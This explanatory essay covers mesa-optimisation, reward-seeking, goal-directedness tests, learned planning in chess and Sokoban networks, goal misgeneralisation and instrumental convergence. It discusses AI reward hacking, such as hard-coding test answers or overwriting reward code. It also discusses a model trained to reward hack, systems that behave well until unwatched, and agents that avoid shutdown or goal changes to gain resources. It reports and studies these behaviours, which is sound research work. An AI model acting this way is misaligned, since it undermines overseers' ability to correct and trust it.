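Saying that a pricing program trained on profit "wants" profit can mean three things. It can mean that training optimised the program for profit, which is a fact about its history. It can mean that the program behaves as if it were pursuing profit, which is a claim about what it would do in various circumstances. Or it can mean that the program represents profit internally and picks prices because of their expected effect on profit.

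Anyone with the training code can confirm the claim about history. Checking the claim about behaviour requires tests in conditions unlike those of training, and checking the claim about representation requires examining the program's internal computations. Even in very simple systems, one of these claims can be true while another is false. The two credit formulas that used missed payments and collections calls had the same training objective, yet they scored applicants differently once the collections desk closed.

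### Optimisers and bottle caps

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through possible parameters for ones that lower the loss.

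A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser. Its designer did all the searching, by considering possible tools and picking one that worked. Hubinger and colleagues say much the same about neural networks that classify images. Training optimises them for low error, but they do not, in general, optimise anything themselves.

Behaviour alone can't show that a system is an optimiser in this sense, partly because any behaviour maximises some objective. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "behavioural objective" for the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimise. For a bottle cap, it might be 1 for doing whatever the cap does and 0 for anything else. The credit formula has an equally empty objective. It returns 0.27 for an applicant with half her credit in use and two missed payments, so it maximises an objective that awards 1 for returning 0.27 for that applicant.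 Nobody could use this objective to predict the score, because they would need to know the score to write the objective down.

A trained model that is itself an optimiser is called a mesa-optimiser, and the objective it uses in its search is its mesa-objective. Training, rather than a programmer, produces the mesa-objective, which can be any objective that led to good performance on the training cases. After training, the model's outputs no longer depend on the training objective, so if the two objectives differ, the mesa-objective guides what the model does in new situations.

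### Selection and control

This definition excludes some powerful systems, as the AI safety researcher Demski (2019) argues in *Selection vs Control*. Demski thinks people use the word "optimisation" for two different kinds of process. A selection process can try many options, gets a score for each, and is judged only by its final output. Gradient descent works like this, so it doesn't matter if its early parameter settings are useless. A control process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, reads its sensors, adjusts its steering and follows a single path, and each adjustment affects what it can do next.

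A controller can be very simple. Suppose a lender wants to make about 100 loans a day, and a program raises the interest rate by 0.01 percentage points for every loan above 100 and lowers it by the same amount for every loan below. If demand jumps to 150 loans, the rate rises by half a percentage point a day until demand falls back. The program never compares possible rates or predicts demand, but it can keep lending near the target through changes nobody foresaw.

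Hubinger and colleagues count only selection as optimisation. Demski agrees that bottle caps are not a concern, but points out that the definition also excludes plants, which achieve complicated things in varied environments without an apparent stored target. It would even exclude a missile that tracks its target with a simple model of the world but steers by formula instead of search. A chess program fits the definition. It is a controller during a real game, because it cannot take back a move, but it chooses each move by running a selection process over imagined continuations. Demski thinks systems become agent-like somewhere before they can run a selection process like this.

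The difference matters for safety because a controller without internal search might still steer the world strongly towards a bad outcome. Demski suggests that such a system could be severely misaligned, but that it would not bring about that outcome by planning to behave well until people stopped watching.

The line between selection and control is blurry, and Demski offers no formal definition. A program that repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts has features of both. Its options stay the same however often it plays, as in selection, but each play wins or loses real money, as in control. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective. Finding a search inside a system is therefore good evidence that it has an objective, but failing to find one does not show that the system is harmless.

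### What a reward does to a policy

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that people confuse what training does with what the trained system pursues when they assume that a trained policy aims at reward. Textbooks suggest this assumption by describing reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a reward.

The arithmetic of a single update helps to explain his argument. Suppose a pricing policy has one parameter, w, and charges a high interest rate with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). REINFORCE, one of the simplest policy-gradient methods, changes w after each action by

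learning rate × reward × slope of the log probability of that action.

The slope for the high rate is 1 − p. If w starts at 0, p is 0.5. Suppose the policy charges the high rate and receives a reward of 10. With a learning rate of 0.1, w rises by 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5, and p rises to 0.62.

The reward was used in this calculation only as a multiplier. Afterwards the policy is just the number 0.5, and you can't tell from that number that the 10 was profit, or that there was a reward at all. If the owner now decides to reward low rates instead, the policy will still charge the high rate 62% of the time until training starts again.

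Turner describes reward as strengthening the computations that led to it. In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that recognised the rubbish and moved the robot's arm. Even if the robot later learns what the button does, there is no particular reason to expect it to press the button, because training has never reinforced computations for pressing it.

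Turner calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses the reward when it can either get the reward or complete the task, but not both. He doubts that training will usually produce one. Training selects policies that earn high reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanied the reward. If the goal was always the only red object in the room, training also selected for reaching red objects. Turner adds that selecting for a quantity need not produce anything that aims at it. For example, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet many people choose not to have children.

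Some learning methods provably converge on the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs assume that the learner explores thoroughly. A real robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. Turner also argues that a capable system that aims to tidy rubbish would avoid pressing a button that gives it reward if it foresaw that doing so would replace that aim.

In 2023 he added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which include REINFORCE and PPO. A model-free method adjusts the policy directly from rewards, without learning to predict what each action will lead to.

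### Does training favour reward-seeking?

Systems that plan with an estimate of reward do optimise it, at least in a limited way. KataGo's search favours moves with a high estimated chance of winning, which is what its training rewarded, and best-of-n sampling picks the answer the reward model scores highest. But both use a stored estimate, so if KataGo's developers changed the reward without retraining the program, it would keep maximising the old estimate.

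Turner's restriction to model-free methods is also less clear-cut than it looks, because a model-free method can produce a policy that responds to reward. Suppose one of two prices earns 1 and the other earns 0, they swap roles from time to time, and the policy's inputs include its own recent prices and profits. A network with some memory can learn to switch prices after a few zeros in a row. It will keep doing so after training ends and its parameters are frozen, which the one-parameter policy could not do.

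Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected more broadly in a comment on Turner's essay. He argued that a system that understands the world well will tend to score higher by choosing actions it expects to earn reward than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour reward-seeking over time. He also considered the comparison with evolution weak evidence, because many things besides a search for high reward shape what people want.

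An example with invented numbers shows where the two sides differ. Suppose that in one of every 1,000 attempts, a system works out what its grader would reward and does that. If these attempts score slightly better, and each round of training multiplies their odds by 1.02, they will make up half of all attempts after about 350 rounds. If no attempts start this way, training cannot make them more common. Christiano expects the advantage to exist and to accumulate. Turner doubts that computations about reward will be present early enough for training to strengthen them.

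Steve Byrnes took a middle position and would have claimed only that a system will not necessarily try to maximise reward. Early in training, completing the task and getting the reward may go together almost perfectly, so a system could come to pursue either or both. Lukas Finnveden replied that this is less plausible when the reward always differs slightly from the task. If people's ratings supply the reward, a system can almost always get slightly more of it by considering which answer the rater will prefer.

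Turner acknowledges that language models have since weakened part of his argument. They learn about rewards and graders from text before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already contain reward-related computations that training can strengthen. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, although he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

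Turner does not accept that reward hacking by language models refutes his view. He distinguishes finding an unintended way to pass a programming test, such as hard-coding the answers, from trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake, such as by overwriting the code that computes it. The distinction is reasonable, but it defines seeking reward more narrowly than he originally did. A model that could have written a proper program but reliably hard-coded the answers instead would be choosing to get the reward without completing the task.

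Better evidence comes from a test that separates what the grader rewards from what users and developers want. In ordinary training the two usually agree, so a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves just like one that pursues the intended aim. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on artificial documents to make them believe that the grader rewards something that conflicts with what users or developers want. They then measured how often each model did what it believed the grader rewarded and how often it did what users or developers wanted.

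The tendency to side with the grader rose over the course of reinforcement learning, as Christiano's argument would predict. The researchers also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open language model, that had been deliberately trained to reward hack. The average shift in behaviour towards the grader's preference was 86% for this version and 33% for the unmodified model. The 86% shows that the test can detect a strong case, but not how common such cases are. The test also can't determine whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Even so, training appears able to move some models towards pursuing reward, which is a weaker claim than that every trained policy pursues it.

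### Testing for a goal

The simplest way to test for a goal is to change the conditions and observe what the system does. Højmark and colleagues, in a companion post titled *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe a game-playing program whose developers rewarded it for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run right. Moving the coin makes it possible to distinguish running right from seeking the coin.

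MacDermott and colleagues proposed a general definition of this kind in 2024, which Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) examine in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. Under this definition, a decision is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that people can predict it by assuming that it optimises that outcome. For example, a mouse in a maze may or may not be looking for cheese. At each two-way junction, a guess of 50% for either turn has a log loss of 0.69. If the mouse turns towards the cheese nine times in ten, the best prediction based on the cheese gives that turn a 90% chance and has an average loss of 0.33. Assuming that the mouse seeks cheese therefore improves the prediction by about 0.37 per junction. The improvement is 0 for a mouse that turns at random and 0.69 for one that always turns towards the cheese.

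A low score can also mean the mouse is bad at mazes. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that tries to account for this. The method measures a system's relevant abilities separately, works out the best result those abilities permit, and compares the system's behaviour with that result.

Researchers can also look inside the system. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined this with behavioural tests in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, text maps of square grids with walls and told it to reach a goal square, one move at a time. The map always showed the whole grid.

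On 7 × 7 grids, 97.3% of the model's moves were on a shortest path, compared with 78.7% on 15 × 15 grids. Turning a grid on its side, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, which suggests the model did not rely on familiar layouts. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

The model was also drawn to the key when the key was useless. With no door in the grid, it still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. When two paths were equally short and only one had a key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data that keys mean progress in games. If so, an association from training was interfering with the goal in its instructions.

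Arghal and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that try to read information from a network's internal activity. The best probe correctly identified about 70% to 76% of the squares on the grid, and on average placed both the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map the probe decoded. The researchers conclude that many mistakes came from the model's imprecise picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness. Some of that 57.9% will be luck, however, because in open areas two of the four possible moves are often equally good.

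A second kind of probe was meant to detect the model's plan. After the model had reasoned about its move in writing, this probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before the reasoning and 25% for guessing. It rarely recovered longer plans. Before the reasoning, it predicted the first five moves correctly in only 7.3% of cases, though this is far better than random guessing.

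Information can be readable from a network without the network using it. To test whether the model used it, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different place. The model's moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either at the text describing the grid or just before the model gave its move. Replacing every layer at the grid text is close to showing the model a different grid, so the experiment gives little evidence about which internal map, if any, guides the moves. The behavioural evidence is stronger, but it supports a goal that came from the instructions, and a credit model takes no instructions.

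### Is there an objective measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no test could measure goal-directedness objectively. Their best argument is that the same behaviour fits both narrow and broad descriptions of a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese might be after that piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. An experimenter can rule out one description by swapping the cheese for something else, but others will always fit the results so far.

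They see similar problems with tests that examine a system's internals. Two systems may pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so a probe that works on one may fail on the other. A goal may also depend on facts outside the system. For example, a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow need not represent cheese at all.

To illustrate the problem, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained probes to identify each network's task from its parameters. The probes did no better than chance, but this may be because they used the raw parameters. Multiplying a linear network's layers together gives a single set of weights that specifies its decision rule exactly, so a probe trained on those combined weights might well have succeeded.

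The dispute draws on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. This is useful when a system is too complicated to predict from its physics or its design. On this view, attributing a goal to a system is justified if it predicts the system's behaviour well, and more than one attribution can do so. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that researchers who rely on Dennett cannot also claim to have found an objective property inside the system. Probes fit better with a rival philosophical view that beliefs and desires are internal states that cause actions.

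Rajcic and Søgaard's argument works against any single number meant to measure how much of a goal a system has, but it doesn't make all attributions of goals equally good. "Seeks the coin" and "runs right" predict different movements once someone moves the coin, and at most one of them will be correct. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching systems in realistic simulations, which would settle many such disagreements.

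### A thermostat, a credit model and a Go engine

Three familiar systems come out differently on the three claims.

| System | What designers or training optimised it for | Does it behave as if pursuing that? | Does it represent that and choose actions for its sake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A steady room temperature | Yes, within narrow limits | It stores a target but does not compare actions |
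| Credit-scoring model | Low log loss on past borrowers | No | No |
| Go engine with tree search | Winning games | Yes, against most opponents | Yes, as an estimated chance of winning |

"It keeps its sensor at 20 degrees" predicts the behaviour of a thermostat set to 20 degrees better than "it wants the room at 20 degrees". Both descriptions predict that the thermostat will run the heating for longer if someone opens a window, but only the first predicts that it will turn the heating off in a cold room if someone puts a hot lamp next to the sensor. In Demski's terms, the thermostat is a simple controller. It represents its target, since it stores the setting and compares it with the reading, but it cannot consider different ways of reaching that target.

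The credit model does less than the thermostat, although its training involved far more optimisation. Its formula stays the same when a recession raises its loss, and it does not lower its scores to prevent defaults, even where that would reduce the loss. The intentional stance does not help predict the model's outputs, because anyone with the formula can calculate them exactly. The lender does pursue profit, through the people who set the cut-off and decide when to retrain the model.

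KataGo behaves much more like a system with a goal. It changes its planned moves when an opponent does something unexpected, and it finds ways to win from positions no one has reached before. Its losses to the ring attack are not evidence against this, because its estimated chance of winning usually stays high until late in those games. It chooses moves that look good according to a badly mistaken estimate, much as the language model sometimes moved sensibly on a blurred map.

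The engine also fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser, because its search compares possible moves by an explicit estimate of the chance of winning. If a programmer changed the search to prefer low estimates, the engine would look for ways to lose. However, KataGo's network also plays strongly without the search. It still behaves as if it were trying to win, but it no longer clearly fits the definition, unless it has learned to look ahead internally. This illustrates Demski's complaint, because the network still steers towards victory.

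Even when the engine uses search, it can only choose moves on a board. The search tree has no branches for distracting the opponent, getting a faster computer or preventing someone from switching the program off, so the search cannot choose them, however much they would improve the engine's chance of winning.

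## Can a narrow system learn to plan, and does planning give it a goal?

KataGo can plan because programmers gave it a tree search. Training can also produce planning that nobody programmed, and researchers have found signs of it in networks that play chess and solve box-pushing puzzles. Such a network might be a mesa-optimiser, with its own objective that differs from the one its developers used in training.

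### Why training might produce a search

A few simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a model gains nothing there by searching. Chess has far too many positions for a model to store a good reply to each. A model that works out a reply to the current position can also handle positions that never came up in training.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a formula. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of options still under consideration. Suppose training can do P bits of work in total, and the task has N situations that each need a completely different response. The trained model can also do x bits of search whenever it meets a situation, but training must first spend f(x) bits on building that search. Training divides the rest of its work among the N situations, so the total for each one is

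(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose training can supply P = 1,000 bits of optimisation, and building a search that adds x bits in each situation uses up f(x) = 10x² of them, a formula invented for this example. With one situation, the best x is only 0.05, so nearly all the optimisation comes directly from training. With 100 situations, a model that doesn't search gets 10 bits in each, while a model with x = 5 gets 7.5 from training and 5 from search, or 12.5 in total. With 200 situations, it is best to use all of training to build a search with x = 10, which doubles the total for each situation from 5 bits to 10. Hubinger and colleagues call their model a toy model with questionable assumptions, but it shows why variety favours search.

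A search procedure can also be much shorter than the behaviour it produces. A list of every turn through one long maze is longer than a general method for solving mazes. Since training tends to favour simple solutions, Hubinger and colleagues suggest that even training on a single maze might produce a model that can solve any maze. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) applies the same reasoning to any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one that only predicts the next word.

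Hubinger and colleagues propose several conditions that would make a learned search more likely. The one-line credit formula meets few of them.

| Condition | Why it favours a learned search | Does the credit formula meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Many situations that need different responses | Training cannot prepare a response to each one | No, one formula covers every applicant |
| A preference for simple solutions | A search is a compact way to produce complicated behaviour | Often, but the formula is already simpler than a search |
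| People in the task | Predicting people who plan may require a model of planning | Slightly, since it predicts what borrowers do |
| Enough capacity | The model must be able to represent a search | No, it can only add up its inputs |
| Memory | The model can save partial results and continue from them | No |
| A path of gradual improvement | Gradient descent makes small changes, and most of them have to help | No, since no parameter values turn the formula into a search |

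A neural network with billions of parameters would have the capacity to learn to plan, but it would have nothing to plan in credit scoring, because it would return one number for each applicant and make no later moves.

The last condition, which Hubinger and colleagues call reachability, could prevent a search from developing even where one would help, because a partly formed search algorithm may be no better than none. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that gradient-based training can teach a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to search to a limited depth. In the paper's construction, a transformer with k layers searches 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 5 steps for five layers and 17 for seven. But the proof relies on carefully chosen training data with the intermediate steps written out. Learning a search from data that contain only good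 moves, or from rewards alone, is harder.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a tree search, as KataGo does. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. The network takes one position and gives a probability for every legal move, which alone is enough for a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Its developers had trained it to match the results of tree searches by an earlier version, so being able to look ahead would have helped it during training.

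The network could also have learned many rules of thumb, such as favouring knight moves that attack two pieces at once. To find positions where such rules would probably fail, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve. They also discarded puzzles that Leela itself got wrong, because for those they would not have known which future moves to look for in the network. This left 22,500 puzzles.

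In one of these puzzles, White wins by sacrificing a knight on the square g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, something inside it should represent the rook move before it chooses the knight move.

This was easier to test because the network keeps a separate set of internal values for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board that changed Leela's top move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle, replacing the values for one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If the replacement made the correct move much less likely, the original values had contained information that the network needed.

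Replacing the tenth-layer values for the square of the player's second move, h4 in the example, reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest reduction from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, averaged only 0.55.

They also found a component that carries this information back to the present choice. It is an attention head, a part of a transformer that moves information between positions, which here are squares. The head often moved information from the square of the later move to the square of the first move. Cutting this connection reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect.

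Finally, a probe trained on the network's internal values identified the square of the later move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random parameters, so the probe was not computing the move by itself. The three results together are much stronger evidence than the probe alone, because the interventions show that the network uses the information.

Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and they tested for look-ahead along only one line of play. Checking a single promising line counts as looking ahead, but search requires comparing several lines and picking the best.

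### How far the look-ahead depends on the position

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended Jenner and colleagues' tests from the third move of a sequence to the fifth and seventh, counting both players' moves. Probe accuracy fell for more distant moves. For the seventh it was low, though still higher than on a random network.

The results also depended on the type of position. The head that carries information back from later moves mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player's next move went to a different square, as in the knight sacrifice. It mattered much less in other patterns, and in some of them no single head had a strong effect. This head was also more important when the sequence ended in checkmate, while another was more active in sequences without one.

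Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with two good first moves, between which the network was split about evenly. Disrupting the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. This is some evidence that the network weighs alternatives, which would make it closer to a search, but Cruz cannot rule out sophisticated pattern matching. A general planner would presumably not need separate machinery for checkmates and captures, so the network may have learned short look-ahead routines for common types of position.

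### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push into a corner can make a level impossible to finish. Players therefore often have to work out a whole route before touching a box.

In 2019 Guez and colleagues trained a network called DRC on Sokoban with model-free reinforcement learning. They gave it no planning module, but it meets several of the conditions in the table. It keeps a memory between moves, runs its three layers three times before each move, and was trained on up to 900,000 levels. They noticed that it solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move, which suggested that it was planning.

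In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plans by training a probe on the network's memory. From the memory for a single square, the probe predicted whether the network would push a box off that square and, if so, in which direction it would next do so. When they drew these predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets.

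As the network runs, the arrows spread forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often along several routes at once. In one level, the network first planned an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which box it planned to move to which target. These examples were selected, but across 1,000 levels the arrows also predicted the network's later moves better the longer it ran.

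To test whether the plans control behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long way of pushing a box to its target. Left alone, the network used the short route. They then changed the network's memory to mark the squares of the short route as ones where no push would happen, and to point the box towards the long route. When they changed the last layer this way, the network pushed the box the long way and solved the level 80.6% of the time. Random changes of similar size achieved this 4.1% of the time. In 200 similar levels where the network itself had two routes to walk, the success rates were 98.8% with the targeted changes and 27.8% with random ones.

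The researchers had designed these levels by hand. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a similar test on difficult standard levels, and their changes redirected the box about half the time. Some attempts failed because the new direction would have left a box stuck. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they counted an attempt as successful if they could redirect the box in any safe direction. In most cases, once they stopped intervening, the network formed a better plan and followed that instead, which it could not have done with a fixed list of moves.

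### Why more time helps

Giving the network six extra steps at the start, during which it could compute but not move, raised the share of levels it solved by 4.7%. In the levels it solved only with those steps, without them it had pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, before working out where the other boxes needed to go. Its plans became longer and more accurate during the extra steps.

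Without extra steps, the network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, but completing a level adds 10, so a short delay can increase the total reward if it prevents an irreversible error. Taufeeque and colleagues found that plans were worse than usual at the start of these circles and improved faster than usual during them. Forcing the network to wait for six steps eliminated about 75% of the early circles. They also trained networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty, and these networks stood still instead of making many of their circles.

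Bush and colleagues examined the network at intervals during training and found that readable plans and the benefit from extra computing time appeared together. This makes it less likely that the plans are a by-product of some other skill. The network can still make only limited use of extra time. Taufeeque and colleagues extended the network to larger boards and tested it on long zigzag corridors, where it failed on grids of 16 × 16 or more no matter how much time they gave it.

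### How the planning works

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explain in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* how the same kind of network builds its plans. The network's memory has many channels, each of which holds one number for every square on the board. Many channels stand for a direction. For example, a high value for a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will move right.

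Suppose a box is four squares to the left of a target, with open floor between them. The network first raises the values for "right" on the squares next to the box and the target. Small sets of weights then copy these values to neighbouring squares, forward from the box and backward from the target, until the two parts of the route meet. A wall in the way produces negative values, which the same weights carry back along the route, erasing it so that another route can replace it. If a square has high values for two directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

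To check that these channels hold the plan, the researchers repeatedly erased what the network had stored in them. Erasing all 59 route channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, and erasing a random 37 of them reduced it by 41.3%. Erasing the 37 channels that did not represent routes reduced it by only 10.5%. The researchers found the same weights for extending routes in four other networks they trained separately.

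The network therefore contains something like a model of what its moves do, although nobody trained it to predict their effects. The weights that copy a "right" value one square to the right encode how a push to the right moves a box.

### Is it a mesa-optimiser?

Taufeeque and colleagues claim that this settles whether "agentic mesa-optimizers" exist. Von Oswald and colleagues had earlier argued that some transformers internally solve a regression problem. Taufeeque and colleagues contrast their network with those transformers, which optimise something but don't act in an environment. FAR AI, the research organisation behind the Sokoban work, had already presented the network as a clear-cut mesa-optimiser in *Pacing Outside the Box*, but warned that it might not behave as a utility maximiser, a system that always picks whatever scores highest on a single scale.

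Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches through options for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The Sokoban network fits the search part of this definition fairly well, because it holds competing partial routes and drops those that hit obstacles. When the researchers removed the connections through which directions suppress each other, two equally good routes both stayed active.

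Whether planning gives the network a goal is harder to establish. Taufeeque and colleagues treat the values in the route channels as a score, since targets raise them and obstacles lower them. But this score doesn't match the training reward. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a longer route should score lower, but the values in the route channels don't depend on length. The network usually picks the shorter route only because it connects the box to the target sooner. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of slides on the work, calls the score only "sort of a value function".

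The 2024 paper defined search as generating several plans, predicting how good each would be and choosing the best. It concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not do this, because the researchers found no stored value for each plan. The later paper explains better how routes compete, but it doesn't show the network scoring complete plans either.

The Sokoban network plans, since it forms routes, rejects bad ones and acts on those that remain. Whether it is also a mesa-optimiser depends on how separate the objective must be from the search. In a Go engine, a programmer can reverse the objective without changing the search. In the Sokoban network, part of the apparent preference for short routes comes from the speed at which values spread. A more convincing test would be to make the network's internal channels register an ordinary square as a target and see whether it plans a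 route there.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The missing step cost is a harmless difference between the reward and what the network learned. The best-known example of a more serious difference comes from Di Langosco and colleagues (2022), whose agent learned to run right in a platform game called CoinRun instead of seeking the coin. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts, when the researchers moved the coin from its usual place at the end of the level, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

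This is goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The reward was correct, unlike a proxy such as the 90-day default label, because the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin. But in every training level, an agent that ran to the end earned the same reward as one that sought the coin, so training could not favour the intended goal. The two credit formulas based on missed payments and collections calls were indistinguishable for the same reason.

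Competence matters because an agent could also miss the coin by falling into a pit. The CoinRun agent could still get through the new levels but went to the wrong place, so its skills had carried over without the intended goal.

The experiment does not show that the agent was a mesa-optimiser. An agent that always moved right and jumped at obstacles, without planning, would also run past the coin. Goal misgeneralisation can happen with or without an internal search. A planner could make the problem worse, though, because it would find new ways to reach the wrong goal when someone blocked the old ones.

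### Breaking the link between two goals

Putting the coin in different places in only a few training levels may not be enough to fix this. Suppose the coin is somewhere else in one level out of 1,000. An agent that always runs to the end has an average reward of 0.999, compared with 1 for an agent that seeks the coin. The difference is tiny, just as KataGo's trouble with rings barely affected its average error rate.

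*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a different training objective, which is to make the agent's largest regret on any level as small as possible. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent gets. An agent that always runs to the end has a regret of 0 on ordinary levels and 1 on levels where it misses the coin. Because the objective depends on the largest regret, a rare type of level counts as much as a common one. The method still needs levels where running to the end doesn't get the coin. If the game can only put the coin at the end, this agent's regret is 0 on every level, so training doesn't correct its goal.

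The same work shows how to tell a wrong goal from poor skills. In one of its games, a simulated mouse collects keys and opens chests. In the levels that separate the goal of collecting keys from the goal of opening chests, the mouse can reach at most three chests, so any key beyond the third is useless. The researchers counted how many keys it carried, but didn't use that count in training. Their results suggest that agents with low scores were still capable enough to pursue the proxy goal of collecting keys. The language model that picked up keys in grids without doors made a similar mistake.

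Developers might also look for the goal inside the network, which is one reason Taufeeque and colleagues give for studying Sokoban. They found the missing step cost this way, but it took detailed work on a network with only 1.29 million parameters. For most systems, varying the training conditions is more practical, though someone must first think of which conditions to vary.

### Planning within a task

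A narrow system can pursue the wrong goal even if that goal doesn't extend beyond its task. The CoinRun agent's unintended goal was to reach a place in the level, and the Sokoban network's plans consist of directions for squares on a grid. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend the network's routes by 1.4. It then solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and its plans were longer but still only for pushing boxes.

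The network learned to walk in circles, giving up some reward for more computing time, because doing so helped it finish Sokoban levels. Of the behaviours in these experiments, this one most resembles seeking computing power in general, which would be worrying in an AI system. However, the network has no representation of the computer it runs on, and it can only move up, down, left or right.

Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about optimisers whose objectives and search procedures generalise to the real world. To become one, the Sokoban network would need three things that planning does not provide: representations of things outside the puzzle, preferences among those things, and actions that could affect them.

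A goal confined to one task can still do damage when the task matters. Suppose a company trains a pricing network on data from years when higher sales always brought higher profits, and the network learns to pursue sales. If costs then rise, it might plan a long series of price cuts that wins customers but loses money on each one. The company could suffer large losses even though the network planned only prices.

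## Does scaling up a narrow optimiser give it wider goals?

Scaling up a system can mean giving it more parameters, data and computation for the task it already does. It can also mean widening the task, or letting the system do more things in the world. Companies often make these changes together, so people can easily attribute the effects of one to another.

| What grows | Credit-scoring model | Go engine |
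|---|---|---|
| Parameters, data and computation | Estimates default risk more accurately | Plays Go better |
| The task | Also predicts fraud, or how borrowers will respond to a letter | Also plays other games, or explains its moves to learners |
| Powers to act | Approves loans, sets interest rates and contacts borrowers without a person checking | Picks its own opponents, or rents more computers for its search |

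### More of the same task

Making a credit model bigger soon stops improving its predictions if the training table stays the same. If 10% of a group of borrowers with identical inputs default, even a model with a billion parameters can't get its average log loss on new borrowers from that group below about 0.325, because the inputs don't distinguish those who will default from those who won't. Learning how banks work, or that it is a program on a bank's computer, would not lower its loss either.

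If the lender added every borrower's bank transactions to the table, a large model would have more to learn. It might develop internal features that nobody labelled, such as one that detects when a borrower has just lost a job. But the model could still use these features only to return a more accurate number. Go leaves much more room for improvement, since no program plays perfectly, but a bigger Go network still only gets better at Go.

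Widening a model's task changes what is useful for it to learn. A model that predicts how borrowers respond to letters has to learn something about how to influence people, which would not have helped the original model with its task.

A system can be given wider powers without any training. A lender could connect the three-parameter formula to its payment system and let it freeze the account of anyone with a score above 40%. The formula would have no more of a goal than before, but its mistakes would do much more harm. Goals are a greater worry in systems that can plan and also have wide powers.

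### Useful for almost any goal

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals would find the same intermediate goals useful. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) traces it mainly to Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. A robot can't fetch coffee or do almost anything else after someone switches it off, so staying on is useful for nearly any goal. Money, computing power and information help with most goals too. An agent also has a reason to stop people from changing its goals, because after the change it would no longer work towards its present ones.

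If this is right, an agent could acquire wide aims without its final goal changing. A pricing agent whose only goal was profit might still seek more computers, or try to avoid being replaced, as a means to more profit.

### A theorem about switching off

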